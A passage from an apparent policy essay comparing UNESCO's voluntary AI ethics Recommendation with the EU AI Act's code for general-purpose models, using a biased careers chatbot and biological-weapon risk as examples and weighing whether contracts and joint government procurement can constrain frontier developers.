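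If the provider did classify the bias as a systemic risk, it would have to take that risk through the rest of the Code's assessment cycle. The provider might also have to report a serious incident if the advice led to a breach of EU equality law, even if it had not listed discrimination as a risk.

UNESCO's approach is better for recognising this harm, while the EU's gives a regulator more power to make the company fix it. For biological weapons, the EU's approach is better in both respects. An employment service has little reason to check whether its careers chatbot runs on a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but the model's provider has to check.

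### Can a voluntary standard make a difference?

One objection to UNESCO's approach is that it cannot constrain the companies that build the most capable models. A frontier developer can ignore the Recommendation without risking a fine, and it can decline to bid for a contract if it dislikes a government's questions. Zandermann notes that private laboratories lead much of frontier development, so supervisors face concentrated market power. A small country's employment service is unlikely to persuade such a company to disclose its training data.

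UNESCO's defenders can reply that most countries need more than rules for a few frontier developers. A country without an AI law still buys software for schools, hospitals and benefit offices. Its officials can use the questionnaire now, and UNESCO suggests writing ethical requirements into contracts. A supplier that promised in its contract to test for gender bias every three months would be legally bound to do so, even though the Recommendation is voluntary.

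I find this reply convincing for public services, but it doesn't answer the objection about frontier developers. A contract can require a supplier to correct biased career advice, but it doesn't give the buyer control over what the developer does with an unreleased model. Governments could gain more influence by buying together. If 30 countries in UNESCO's network asked for the same bias tests, a developer would have a stronger commercial reason to provide them, though it could still refuse.
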